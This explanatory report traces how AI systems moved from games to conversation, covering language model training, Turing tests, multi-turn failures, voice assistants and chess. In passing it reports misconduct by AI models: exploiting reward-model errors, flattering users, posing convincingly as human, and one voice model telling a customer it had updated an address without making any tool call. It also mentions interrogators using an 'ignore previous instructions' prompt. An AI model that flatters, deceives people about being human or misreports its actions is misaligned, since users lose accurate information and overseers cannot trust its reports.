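The roboticist Hans Moravec explained the gap between games and everyday skills differently. In 1988 he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers well, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. The popular version is that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. The usual explanation is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, but arithmetic and chess are too recent to have been refined this way. Sight and movement therefore feel effortless, although they require a great deal of computation.

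Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claims more cautiously that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

Critics object that such examples are selective. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* argues that people remember the surprising cases and forget the rest, such as single-digit arithmetic, which is easy for both people and computers, and geopolitical forecasting, which is hard for both. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, and that it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation.

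The objection is strong against the popular version. A fair test would choose tasks without regard to how machines do on them, then compare how hard they are for people and for machines. Erdil's weaker claim could survive such a test, but a weak correlation does little to predict which task machines will master next. The availability essay, for example, lists protein folding as hard for both people and computers, yet AlphaFold now predicts protein shapes better than any person. The five properties fit this case better, because a computer can score a predicted shape by comparing it with one measured in a laboratory. They could also suffer from selection, since they are easiest to see in games that computers have already won. Their advantage is that they predict which step of a method should fail, and those predictions were correct for poker and StarCraft.

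### Data and computing power as a rival explanation

Another possibility is that conversation never needed a formal score, and the assistants of the 2010s only lacked data and computing power. The Winograd test is good evidence for this. It had two options per question and an answer key from the beginning, but programs made almost no progress until researchers trained large networks on huge amounts of text. Most of that text had been available for years, so researchers had probably lacked the computing power and the networks to use it.

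The test only partly separates the two explanations, because it provided a score but not unlimited practice. Davis could write only about three schemas an hour, and the standard collection contained only 285 sentences. Paid online workers later wrote a set of about 44,000, which gave programs much more to train on, although many of the sentences were flawed.

Pluribus had rules, a score and a simulator, and it needed very little data or computing power to beat poker professionals. It used no human games, and computing its basic strategy took eight days on a single server, at a cost Brown and Sandholm put at about $144. AlphaStar had the same three things but far more actions to choose from, and it needed human games and 44 days on hundreds of specialised chips.

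The two explanations overlap, because language models also have a score, which measures how well they predict the next word. Any document can supply these predictions, and the correct answers are already in the text. The model has access to all the preceding text, the vocabulary is finite, and every page provides more practice. Data and computing power made it possible to learn from this score on a large scale.

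However, the score measures how well a program predicts what people write, not whether a reply is true, kind or useful. AlphaGo's first policy network also learned by predicting people's moves, and it was far weaker than the complete program. Too little computing power is therefore the better explanation of why the early assistants could not chat. The lack of a score for good replies explains why no program has started with random words and become a good companion by talking to itself, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself. Conversations with a countable outcome, such as a booking or a sale, are partial exceptions, because a program can learn from that outcome.

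## How did language models learn to converse?

Good conversation has no score, so developers trained language models on substitutes for one. A model first learns to predict text, then learns to write replies that people are likely to prefer. More recently, developers have added training on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answer.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the network calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

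p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The loss at that position, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −ln p(the token that came next)

It is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Suppose the text so far is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown", the next word is "suitcase", and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The network scores "box" at 2, "suitcase" at 1 and "bear" at 0, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41.

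To reduce the loss, the training program pushes the right token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to its own p. Here the pushes are +0.76 for "suitcase", −0.67 for "box" and −0.09 for "bear". If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the probability of "suitcase" would rise to 0.55 and the loss would fall to 0.60. In practice the program moves the scores by changing the network's weights, and it changes them only slightly each time because the same weights are also used to predict every other text.

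A model trained on varied text becomes broad because its loss falls whenever it picks up a regularity in any kind of text, whether a recipe, a court judgment or a list of chess moves. Engineers do not have to define cooking or law as a task. The makers of an intent-based assistant had to foresee that someone might want an earlier alarm if it snowed, whereas a language model can learn from the conditional requests that appear in ordinary text in thousands of wordings.

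The training text also contains conversations, such as interviews, plays and forum threads, so the model learns what tends to follow a question, which is not always an answer. On a page of quiz questions, another question usually follows "What is the capital of France?", and a model with no further training may well continue in that way.

### Learning from preferences

To turn such a model into an assistant, developers usually begin by paying people to write good replies to sample requests. They then train the model to predict those replies, using the same loss as before. This works, but good replies are expensive to write, and people can recognise one more easily than they can write one. So in the next stage the model writes two replies to the same request and a person chooses the better one. Comparisons also avoid a problem with the Alexa Prize ratings, where one user might give a 4 to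 a conversation that another would give a 3.

A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices. It gives each reply a number r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If replies A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. This is the Elo formula on another scale, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 rating points. Training minimizes −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the person's actual choice, so the reward model learns to give preferred replies higher rewards.

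The language model then learns by reinforcement. It writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely, much as DeepMind's program did with the winning moves of AlphaGo's policy network. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model:

r − β · ln(p_new / p_old)

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current and the starting model give to the reply, and β is a constant. If the current model is ten times as likely to write the reply, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23.

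Preference training had a large effect. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the replies of a version of GPT-3 trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original, with 175 billion. The smaller model cannot have had more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size, but it was better at giving people what they had asked for.

### What a learned reward gets wrong

A reward model is trained on only a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, including replies that score highly by mistake. Wang and colleagues' adversary exploited KataGo in a similar way, by steering play into positions that KataGo's value network misjudged. The penalty above is mainly meant to prevent the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors. It keeps the language model close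 to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably.

More comparisons would reduce these errors but would not help when people prefer the worse reply. They may choose a reply because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

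Flattery was still common in the models of late 2026. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes a test in which 16 models continued real conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 checked their replies for flattery, human-like speech and other undesirable behaviour. The best performer, Grok 4.7, failed 20.1% of the checks, and GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on opening replies but 14th in longer conversations, and Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from fifth to 11th, mainly because both flattered users and wrote as if they were human far more often in the longer conversations. The test does not identify the cause of the flattery. Preference training is a plausible cause, but people also flatter each other in the text that models learn to predict.

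### Passing as a person

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator talked to the person and the machine at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The researchers gave some models only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. They gave others the same instruction and the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human, over 1,023 games. A score of 50% means they could not tell the difference.

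| System | Prompt | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | none, a fixed script | 23% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% |

A machine would also score 50% if the interrogators were guessing. But they identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as a machine most of the time, so they were paying at least some attention.

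Because the five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games with the persona prompt, Llama 3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. These conversations were nearly as long as the Alexa Prize's 20-minute target, but they were typed rather than spoken, and nobody rated how enjoyable they were.

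The persona made a large difference. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is a fair defence of the claim that the models passed. Still, the minimal prompt stated that GPT-4.5 was in a Turing test, and the model did not find a way to sound like an ordinary person on its own.

A score of 73% is also odd, since a perfect imitation of people should get 50%. Interrogators chose the witness who best fitted their idea of a person. Some picked ELIZA because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. This behaviour fits Jones and Bergen's suggestion that the test measures how human a system seems rather than how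 intelligent it is.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to fail in Finnish, because it has much less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, using a persona prompt the model had written. Judges made 17 correct final choices and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in 3. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. This makes a large advantage for the judges unlikely, but it doesn't show that Finns cannot tell the model from a human. The software also helped the model by giving it the length of the human's answer to match.

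The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. In 23 rounds they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In earlier experiments, language was the most reliable clue for identifying people who were pretending to belong to a group.

### Getting lost over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can combine facts from different messages, which small talk rarely requires. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic and writing, and split each into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before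 Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. A smaller language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Average performance was 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces than when it came all at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 97% to 73% on programming. The rewording did not cause the drop, since models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance.

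Laban and colleagues gave every model each problem ten times, which let them separate two possible causes, lower aptitude and greater unreliability. They measured aptitude by a model's score in the best tenth of runs, and unreliability by the gap between the best and worst tenths. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16%, and the models could usually still solve the problem on a good run. But unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points on a scale of 100.

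Failures usually began when the model answered too early. For example, a model asked when Jay will be ready may assume a rate and a target, produce a number, and then patch that answer as the facts arrive instead of starting again. Even splitting an instruction into two parts caused this. When the user repeated everything at the end, GPT-4o's score across four tasks recovered from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it reached when given the full instruction at the start. Preference training may encourage early answers, because a rater comparing two single replies is likely to prefer one that looks complete to one that asks a question. Laban and colleagues did not test this explanation.

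Newer models appear to have the same weakness, but its size is uncertain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reused 414 of these tasks with eight models. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with the whole task in one message to 55.4% over several turns. The eight included some fairly recent models but none of the largest. The table gives accuracy for four of them, first in one message and then over several turns.

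| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96% → 93% | 99% → 99% | 97% → 88% | 45% → 25% |
| Arithmetic | 95% → 77% | 97% → 73% | 95% → 65% | 76% → 34% |
| Database queries | 94% → 43% | 99% → 42% | 94% → 42% | 79% → 22% |
| Software commands | 87% → 41% | 98% → 38% | 95% → 51% | 93% → 56% |

In programming, the gap has nearly closed for two of the newer models. The bottom row is suspicious because a small model from 2024 beat every newer one over several turns. *Found in Conversation* (2026) offers a likely reason. The program that marks the software commands requires a strict format, and it rejected some correct commands from two other models. The three newer models also have almost identical scores on database queries, which suggests a limit in the test rather than three separate failures. The arithmetic results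 are harder to dismiss because the marking program only has to find a number.

Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user suggest a change and then reject it. This lowered average accuracy by a further 8 points, although about half of that drop also occurred when the user only asked two questions about the task. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each does 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then withdrew it. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, when the right answer is $6. The rejected detail appeared in about 60% of the new errors.

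Studies with other designs give mixed results. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but the follow-up questions may be harder. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a smaller fall for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups, and cautions that its marking method may explain some of the difference. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found the loss on questions that require several facts, and it remained when the model could look up documents.

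By contrast, *ChainWorld* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more chains of computer tasks when the tasks arrived one at a time than when they arrived together, though no model completed more than 31% of the chains. This does not necessarily contradict Laban and colleagues, who argue that models struggle when one task is spread over several messages. In *ChainWorld*, each message can contain a complete task, so the model has less to deal with at once.

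Training can also reduce the weakness. *Found in Conversation* describes a method in which models teach themselves to answer a split problem as they would the complete one. The method recovered between 75% and 100% of the lost performance, although it made the smallest model somewhat worse at complete problems. Chen and colleagues raised the average accuracy of four models by 11 points with a similar method.

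### Answers that a program can check

Preference training scores a model's answers according to people's taste. For mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests, developers can instead score answers by whether they are correct. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a checking program gives each correct solution 1 and the rest 0. The training program then makes every token in a solution more likely if the solution scored above the average for that problem, and less likely if it scored below. The further the score is from the average, the larger the change.

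If two of eight solutions are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct solution counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be hard, but ones the model can sometimes solve. Wang and colleagues started their adversary against weak versions of KataGo for the same reason.

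The method resembles AlphaGo's self-play rule, which applies a game's result to every move, and it also lets a model improve beyond its examples. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for R1-Zero, a model trained this way directly after next-token training. Its score on a competition for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek did not show the model worked solutions in this stage. The model learned to write longer chains of reasoning because they more often ended in the right answer.

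AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is even closer to a game. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The position is the list of statements still to prove, a move is the next line of the proof, and a finished proof that passes the check is a win. There are infinitely many possible lines, so a language model proposes a few promising ones, as the policy network did in Go, and a search based on AlphaZero's explores them. A Go program can practise by playing against itself, but AlphaProof needed problems to practise on, so DeepMind used a language model to translate a large collection of problems written in ordinary language into millions of formal statements. Faulty translations were often still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

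At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. Hassabis writes that a year later a version of Gemini, a general-purpose model, reached gold-medal level with an approach inspired by AlphaGo.

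In the same retrospective, from March 2026, Hassabis says he thinks general AI will need to combine Gemini's model of the world with AlphaGo's search and planning, and to call on specialised tools, such as AlphaFold when it needs a protein's structure. On this view, narrow systems would remain in use as tools for a general one. He also thinks a general system should be creative enough to invent a game as deep as Go, not just find a new strategy for it.

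Hassabis runs a company that is building such systems, so his confidence is not neutral evidence. The mathematics results support his view that search and reinforcement learning can strengthen a language model, but they are weaker evidence that this would work in fields where checking is slow. He mentions an AI system that reached the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance as researchers at Imperial College London. But the evidence for that hypothesis came from the researchers' years of experiments, and no training program could wait that long for each reward.

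This kind of training doesn't automatically improve conversation either. Laban and colleagues tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and both got as lost in conversation as the other models. Their replies were about a third longer than the other models' replies, and longer replies tended to contain more unfounded assumptions.

### Does broader imitation amount to generality?

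Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that language models are broad but not general. He argues in *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance*, published in Mind Matters, that engineers always begin by choosing a representation of the problem and a fixed series of steps to run on it. Deep Blue represented chess as a tree of positions, and a language model represents language as a series of tokens. Larson argues that each choice leaves out most of the world, so a system can become very strong within its representation without coming closer to general intelligence. He attributes the breadth of language models to the quantity of text they are trained on, and sees their invented facts and brittle reasoning as signs that they have statistics about language instead of understanding.

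Larson is right about where the breadth comes from, but the rest of his argument would mean that no program could be general, whatever it could do, because every program runs fixed steps on some representation. A fixed design also does not imply a fixed set of tasks. An ordinary computer processes only ones and zeros, yet it can run a chess engine or a payroll. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks a system can do, so by their definition a system with a wider range is more general. Larson seems to mean something closer to understanding, and results on tasks cannot settle that dispute. His 2025 claim that GPT-5 showed the limits of making models larger is also out of date, because much stronger models have appeared since.

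"Imitation" describes next-token training well, but not the training that follows. R1-Zero and AlphaProof improved by finding solutions that passed a check, whether or not a person had written anything similar. For conversation, Segersven and Henttonen argue that dismissing a passed Turing test as surface mimicry understates the competence involved, because talking like a member of a group depends on unstated knowledge that people normally acquire by living in it. Their point has limits, since in an earlier Turing test they describe, conducted among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

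The multi-turn experiments support the critics better than Larson's own examples do. Jay's snowball problem contains the same facts whether they come in one message or five, so a model that fully understood the problem should solve it either way. Extra training can remove most of the loss in performance, so the cause is probably not a permanent limit of predicting tokens. But the models needed that training even though they could already solve the problems and had learned from an enormous number of written conversations.

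## Why do voice assistants rebuilt on language models still fail at simple requests?

The intent-based assistants of the 2010s could set an alarm, but not one that depended on the weather. Language models can interpret that kind of request, so Amazon, Google and Apple rebuilt their assistants around these models. In February 2025, The Decoder's *Apple and Amazon grapple with generative AI's inherent unreliability* summarised press reports that wrong answers and inconsistent performance in testing had delayed both the new Alexa and the new Siri.

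Amazon opened Alexa+ to a limited group in March 2025 and to all US customers in February 2026. It runs on Amazon's Nova models and on Anthropic's models, and Amazon (2026) reports that customers interact with it more than twice as much as before. Google's Gemini for Home began to replace Google Assistant on smart speakers in October 2025, according to Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions*. Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 Google was still releasing improvements to an early-access version of the assistant.

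Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on June 8, 2026, and released it as a beta with iOS 27 in September. People who installed iOS 27 still had to join a waiting list, according to TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone*.

### One command, two designs

When someone says, "Turn off the kitchen light," an intent-based assistant matches the request to a fixed command with one slot for the device. It may get the words wrong, but when it gets them right, it runs the same code every time and produces the same result.

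A language model receives the words along with a description of the tools it can use and a list of the devices in the home. It then writes a tool call, a structured command that other software carries out, such as

set_power(device = "kitchen_ceiling", on = false)

To turn off the kitchen light on request, the model has to treat the sentence as a command rather than conversation, choose the right tool, determine whether "the kitchen light" includes the lamp on the counter, and copy the device's name exactly. It should also wait for the software to confirm the change before reporting that the light is off.

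The model writes the call one token at a time. If the call has 20 tokens and the model gets each right with a probability of 99.9%, the whole call is right with a probability of

0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

These numbers are invented, and developers can improve on them by always taking the most probable token and rejecting badly formed calls. But a well-formed call can still be for the wrong lamp. The model's output also depends on the rest of its input, including earlier conversation and any newly added devices, so the same words can produce a different call the next day.

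Voice assistants also have to respond quickly. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* puts a suitable delay for live conversation at under half a second. OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to start speaking at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at a high one. On a test of spoken reasoning questions, it scored 71.8% at the lowest setting and 96.6% at the high one. Those questions are much harder than a request about a light, but an assistant has to handle both, and when it chooses how long to reason, it has not yet identified which kind it has heard.

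One way around this is a hybrid design, in which a small, fast program handles the most common commands, much as the older assistants did, and passes everything else to a language model. The risk is that the program will handle requests it should have passed on. For example, "Turn off the kitchen light when the oven has finished" begins like a simple command, and a program that matches only the first half will turn the light off immediately.

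The companies give few details of how they divide the work. Apple describes models that run on the device, models that run on its servers, and a "system orchestrator" that connects Siri AI to an index of the user's data and a set of app tools. Google (2026) reports in its release notes that a more streamlined way of recognising device commands saved up to 1.5 seconds on lights and plugs in April 2026. This saving is consistent with a fast path for simple commands, though other changes could have the same effect.

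### How reliable is reliable enough?

A success rate of 98% sounds high. For a household that gives 20 commands a day, it means

20 × 7 × 0.02 = 2.8

failures a week. If failures are independent, the chance of a week without any is 0.98¹⁴⁰, or about 6%. To fail only once a month, the assistant would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

People also care whether failures are predictable. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a test of voice agents, measures Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. Two assistants could each succeed 95% of the time across 20 commands but have different Pass^4 scores. If one always fails at the same command and never at the others, its score is 95%. If the other fails at random 5% of the time on every command, its score is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A household can learn to avoid one broken command, but it cannot plan around random failures. The old assistants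 were closer to the first kind, at least when they recognised the words correctly, which may be why some people found them more dependable despite their limits.

### What reviewers found

The clearest improvement is in understanding loose or hesitant speech. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) reports that the old Alexa regularly misunderstood a five-year-old who said "um", paused and repeated words, while Alexa+ understood him almost every time. When the reviewer remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the fan. Yet for weeks it did not recognise a motorised kitchen curtain that the old Siri could operate. It also got both addresses wrong when the reviewer tried to order an Uber, although it gave his home address correctly when asked. The model apparently had access to the right address but failed to put it in the tool call.

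Early versions were also slow. In February 2026, Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)* found that Gemini for Home was noticeably slower than its predecessor and not reliably more accurate, though it could carry out several commands given in one sentence.

Alexa+ seems to have become faster since its early versions. VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026) summarises a year-long test by one user, who found the wait for timers and general questions fell from 10–15 seconds to 3–5. The assistant still could not reliably make coffee with a connected Bosch machine, and it added an unwanted item to a food order. The user had spent months deleting old routines and duplicate devices, which may explain some of the improvement in controlling her home.

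In November 2026, mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* reported that Alexa+ tried to turn up the heating when asked to set a named lamp to a certain brightness. The reviewer went back to the old Alexa after a week. Several readers replied that Alexa+ worked well for them, and one said that the initial delays had mostly gone after about five weeks.

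Siri AI also had mixed results. According to Tom's Guide's *Apple's Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+ on Apple HomeView*, the assistant found restaurants near a New York park within a given price and rating, then drafted a message with their addresses and best dishes. When asked for a pizza on HomeView, Apple's new home display, it offered to make a phone call, while Alexa+ could order one through Uber Eats. Siri AI lacked that feature, but it also failed at an ordinary search on Apple TV, where a request for the Audrey Hepburn film set in Rome produced a list of Christmas films.

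These reviews are anecdotal. Each reviewer used an assistant in a particular home with particular devices, and none counted the commands that worked. Failures, such as a light that stays on, are also easier to remember than successes. The reviews show that certain faults exist, but not whether any of these assistants succeeds 98% of the time.

### Tests of spoken agents

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight. A model passed a task only if it left the company's database in the right state and told the customer the required information. Another language model played the customer, using a synthetic voice. "Clean" calls had American accents and no background noise or interruptions. "Realistic" calls added varied accents, street noise, coughs, interruptions and asides to other people.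 Text models had already attempted the same tasks.

| Model | Text | Clean speech | Realistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's voice model | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's voice model | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's voice model | – | 31% | 26% |

Speech can't be blamed for the whole gap between 85% and 38%, because the text and voice models are different. The best voice model on clean calls nearly matched GPT-4.1, and neither used a separate reasoning stage. This suggests that much of the gap came from the lack of time to reason. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports a later result that also points to reasoning. An xAI voice model with reasoning reached 67% in April 2026, up from 38% for the best model about two months earlier. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, which sells customer-service AI, but the company has published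 the test so that others can repeat it. A cleaner comparison would give one model the same tasks in text and in speech, and Sierra says it has yet to publish one.

Adding one difficulty at a time to the shopping tasks had very different effects on the three models. Varied accents cut the success rate of xAI's model from 48% to 30% but barely affected Google's. Interruptions and other natural turn-taking cut Google's from 45% to 33%, while xAI's result rose slightly. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are only a rough guide to how real speakers would fare.

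Ray and colleagues also measured turn-taking. OpenAI's model responded whenever it should have, but it ignored only 6% of the coughs, "mm-hmms" and asides that needed no response. Google's ignored 54% of them but scored only 69% for responding when it should. xAI's ignored the most, 57%, but interrupted the customer on 84% of turns. A home assistant needs to be good at both responding and staying silent, because people at home also talk to each other.

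*Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes another test, in which paid participants talked to two unidentified systems about the same task and chose the one they preferred. Fifteen of the scenarios, such as ordering takeaway food, required a tool call. The best system, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, completed 94.7% of these tasks. At that rate, someone making 20 requests a day would see about one fail, although ordering food is harder than switching off a light.

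Participants liked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal reasoning setting best, but it completed only 74.6% of the tasks. GPT-Realtime-2 completed 89.8%, but its preference rating was 132 points lower, which under the Elo formula means people would prefer the Gemini model in about 68% of direct comparisons. Artificial Analysis found that people liked quick, natural-sounding replies, and that some conversations sounded successful even though the final tool call had failed. A company that trained or chose its assistant mainly on such preferences could end up with one that is pleasant to talk to but less likely to do what people ask.

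The results also suggest that a voice agent can do well without the newest design. One system from ElevenLabs turns speech into text, passes it to GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, and reads the reply aloud. It completed 90.5% of the tasks.

Neither test measures the assistants in people's homes. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic voice model completed 57.1% of the tasks on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, but this is not a score for Alexa+, which combines several models with Amazon's own software.

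### Model, speech or connection?

Google's release notes are the most detailed public record of what goes wrong in a home assistant. The table adds later fixes reported in Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Just Got Massive Updates* (2026), ID.nl's *Gemini in Google Home wordt slimmer* and GoogleWatchBlog's *Smart Home* (2026). The last column is inferred from the descriptions, since Google does not give the causes of most faults.

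| Fault | Fix announced in 2026 | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn off the kitchen" could affect more than the lights | March | model, or the device list it receives |
| Alarms confused a.m. with p.m. | May | model |
| "Turn them back on" sometimes lost its meaning after "turn off the living-room light" | November | model |
| The assistant cut people off before they had finished | March and April | speech |
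| Background talk set off replies | June | speech |
| Devices appeared offline because a link to the manufacturer's account had expired | April | connection |
| A sleep timer for music was sometimes not set | November | unclear |

Users often cannot tell why a request failed. When the sleep timer doesn't stop the music, the model may have failed to write the tool call, or it may have written a correct one that the music software did not carry out. Requests can also fail because the device list lacks information. Google's March update used manufacturers' data to identify a device named "Table Glow" as a lamp, so that "turn on the lights" would include it. Without that information, even a very capable model could reasonably leave it off.

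Ray and colleagues had two people identify the first serious error in each of 91 failed calls. The voice model was responsible in 77 of them. In 41, it reasoned badly or made something up, as when it told a customer it had updated an address when it had made no tool call. In 26, it got the customer's words wrong, often a name or email address that the customer had spelled out. The other ten were timeouts or failures to respond. The sample covers only tasks that text models had completed or that most of the voice models had completed on clean calls. This leaves out tasks too hard for the models even in easier conditions, so reasoning errors may account for a larger share of all failures than of these.

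These counts don't measure failures caused by faulty connections, because the simulated tools responded instantly. Connections in real homes are less reliable. Younker (2026), in *Amazon Alexa was down*, reported an outage on July 23, 2026 that cut the link between Alexa and Ring security devices, and a better model would not have helped. The curtain that Alexa+ overlooked for weeks was probably also a problem with the device list or connection, since it began to work without any change in how the reviewer asked.

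Older assistants also had speech and connection faults. The main new source of failure is the model's freedom to interpret a plain command, which also lets it turn on a fan when someone says the bathroom is damp. Companies can restrict that freedom for common commands or have the assistant ask when a request is ambiguous. Since November 2026, Google's Gemini has asked users in homes with several bedrooms which one they mean instead of guessing. This should prevent some mistakes, but users have to answer a question before the light comes on.

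## Can a general-purpose model play as well as a specialised engine?

In late 2026, general-purpose models still play chess far worse than specialised engines, even though a position fits into one line of text, the rules never change, and software can check every move. The best are now about as strong as a good club player, whereas many models from 2024 and 2025 could not reliably beat an opponent that moved at random.

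### Games against random moves

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 language models against a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On its turn it could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It forfeited the game if it gave three invalid replies in a row or went ten exchanges without moving. The table separates reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, from the rest.

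| Models | Won | Drew | Lost by forfeit | Lost by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| 29 other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 71.9% | 2.8% |

The random player rarely checkmated its opponent. Most models without a reasoning stage lost because they failed to give a valid reply, and those that avoided this usually could not finish the game. GPT-4o, for example, drew 90% of its games, which ran on average almost to the test's limit of 100 moves. The 0.7% figure therefore measures how well models follow instructions as much as how well they play chess. Only one model, o3 at its medium reasoning setting, won every game.

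The researchers then matched some of the better models against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. Its weakest level is rated about 250 on the scale of Chess.com, a popular chess site, and each further level adds about 125 points. They gave each model the rating at which its expected total score across all its games equals its actual score. For example, a model that played only the 750-rated level and scored half the points would be rated 750. If it scored a quarter of them, it would be rated 750 − 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 559. The best model tested this way was o3 at its low setting, rated 758, which is slightly above the site's average player and far below a master.

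### Ratings in November 2026

An independent online leaderboard rates newer models by their games against each other and against a few chess programs with well-established ratings on Lichess, a free chess site. The table shows some of its ratings in mid-November 2026.

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos, a chess engine | 2357 (fixed) | – | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
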